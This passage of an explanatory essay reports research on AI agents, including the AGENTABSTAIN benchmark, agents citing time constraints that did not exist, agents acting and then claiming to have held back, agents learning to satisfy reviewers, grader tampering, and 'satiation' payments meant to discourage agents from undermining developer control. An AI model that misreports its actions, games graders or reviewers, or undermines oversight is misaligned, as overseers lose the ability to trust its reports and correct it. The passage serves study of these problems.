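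The rule clearly puts staying within the rules ahead of finishing the task. What counts as working around a rule is harder to define because, as OpenAI notes, people sometimes want agents to find hidden shortcuts. An agent that minimizes effort could also use permission to fail as an excuse, much as Greenblatt's agents cited time constraints that didn't exist. An overseer could ask the agent which rule stopped it, then check whether that rule applied.

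### Whether agents know when to stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognize when they shouldn't act. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair but hold back from the other, which differs in a single respect, such as a missing tool or a conflict between two records. To hold back correctly, the agent has to refuse explicitly or ask for clarification.

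A model passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses. An agent that acts at random with probability p passes with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%. None of the 17 models passed 60% of the pairs.

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
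| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

In every row, the share of pairs passed is close to the product of the other two figures, as we would expect if a model's success at a task were almost unrelated to whether it would hold back from the altered version. Making agents better at finishing tasks therefore won't necessarily make them better at holding back.

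All the models except Opus 4.7 did better at acting than at holding back, even though refusing would usually have taken less work. This counts against a general preference for low effort. Training that mostly rewards completed tasks could explain the pattern, although the test can't show what caused it.

When agents should have held back, they did so correctly in 59.9% of runs and simply went ahead in 19.7%. In another 17.8%, they took no harmful action but didn't refuse or ask for clarification. An overseer would have trouble telling these silent halts from premature stopping. In the remaining 2.6%, agents acted and then claimed to have held back, so an overseer who read only their final message would have believed nothing had happened.

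Some mistakes came from acting in the wrong order, as when seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. But in 74% of the failures where the problem came to light only during the work, the agent went ahead after seeing the problem in a tool's output. Agents were also no more careful when the stakes were higher. They refused 63.0% of tasks that would change something and 62.0% of tasks that only asked for information.

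Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model, and developers have since released newer models. Language models generated the tasks, but three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, and each judged at least 94 of them well designed.

### Agents that want to look successful

If agents pursue apparent success, better checks should lead to better work. But an agent responds to the check it expects, which may not be the real one. Many of the agents in OpenAI's incident already had the right answer but kept going, in some cases for days, because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

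A check can also become less reliable once agents work toward passing it. Greenblatt noticed that reviewers were somewhat worse at judging a project's quality when its agents had been using regular reviews to decide what to do next. He suspects the agents had learned to satisfy reviewers in general. It therefore makes sense to keep a final check separate from the feedback agents receive as they work.

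Another approach, called satiation, is to give an agent what it wants when that is easy and harmless. For example, if an agent wants a high score, its developers can simply give it one. The reasoning is similar to that for feeding people who might otherwise steal food, because a desire that isn't good in itself causes little trouble when it can be satisfied honestly.

The developers would first find out what the agent wants, partly by offering it choices between a guaranteed payment and a gamble. They would then promise it most of its maximum payment as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. One version of the payment is

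$U + (1-U)s$

where U is the guaranteed share and s is the score for the agent's work, both between 0 and 1. If the developers catch the agent undermining their control, it gets nothing.

Suppose honest work would score 0.5, while tampering with the grader would give a perfect score but carry a 10% chance of getting caught. Without a guarantee, the expected reward is 0.5 for honesty and 0.9 for tampering. A guarantee of 0.9 raises the expected reward for honesty to 0.95 but leaves tampering at 0.9. In general, tampering is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below (1 − U)(1 − s), where U is the guarantee and s is the honest score, so this guarantee lowers the threshold from 50% to 5%.

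Supporters of satiation admit that it might make agents try less hard. Under the formula, the guarantee reduces the reward for working by the same factor as the reward for cheating. Without a guarantee, improving honest work from a score of 0.5 to 0.9 raises the reward by 0.4. With a guarantee of 0.9, the same improvement adds only 0.04, so an agent that considers the extra effort as bad as losing 0.1 of reward will now stop early.

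An agent that cared only about its score would still pursue the small bonus. An agent that also wants to help might work well for that reason, and satiation could give that motive more influence on hard-to-check tasks, where seeking a high score does the most damage. Developers might also restore the lost effort with further training, but the agent might then no longer be satisfied with small rewards.

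Satiation would do little to restrain an agent with ambitions that are hard to satisfy, such as gaining lasting power, and could make things worse by leaving those ambitions as its main motive. Even supporters of satiation don't expect it to work once AIs are vastly more powerful than people. It also depends on agents believing the developers' promises and revealing what they want. In one of two early trials, Claude Opus 4.6 reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it refused to choose anything.
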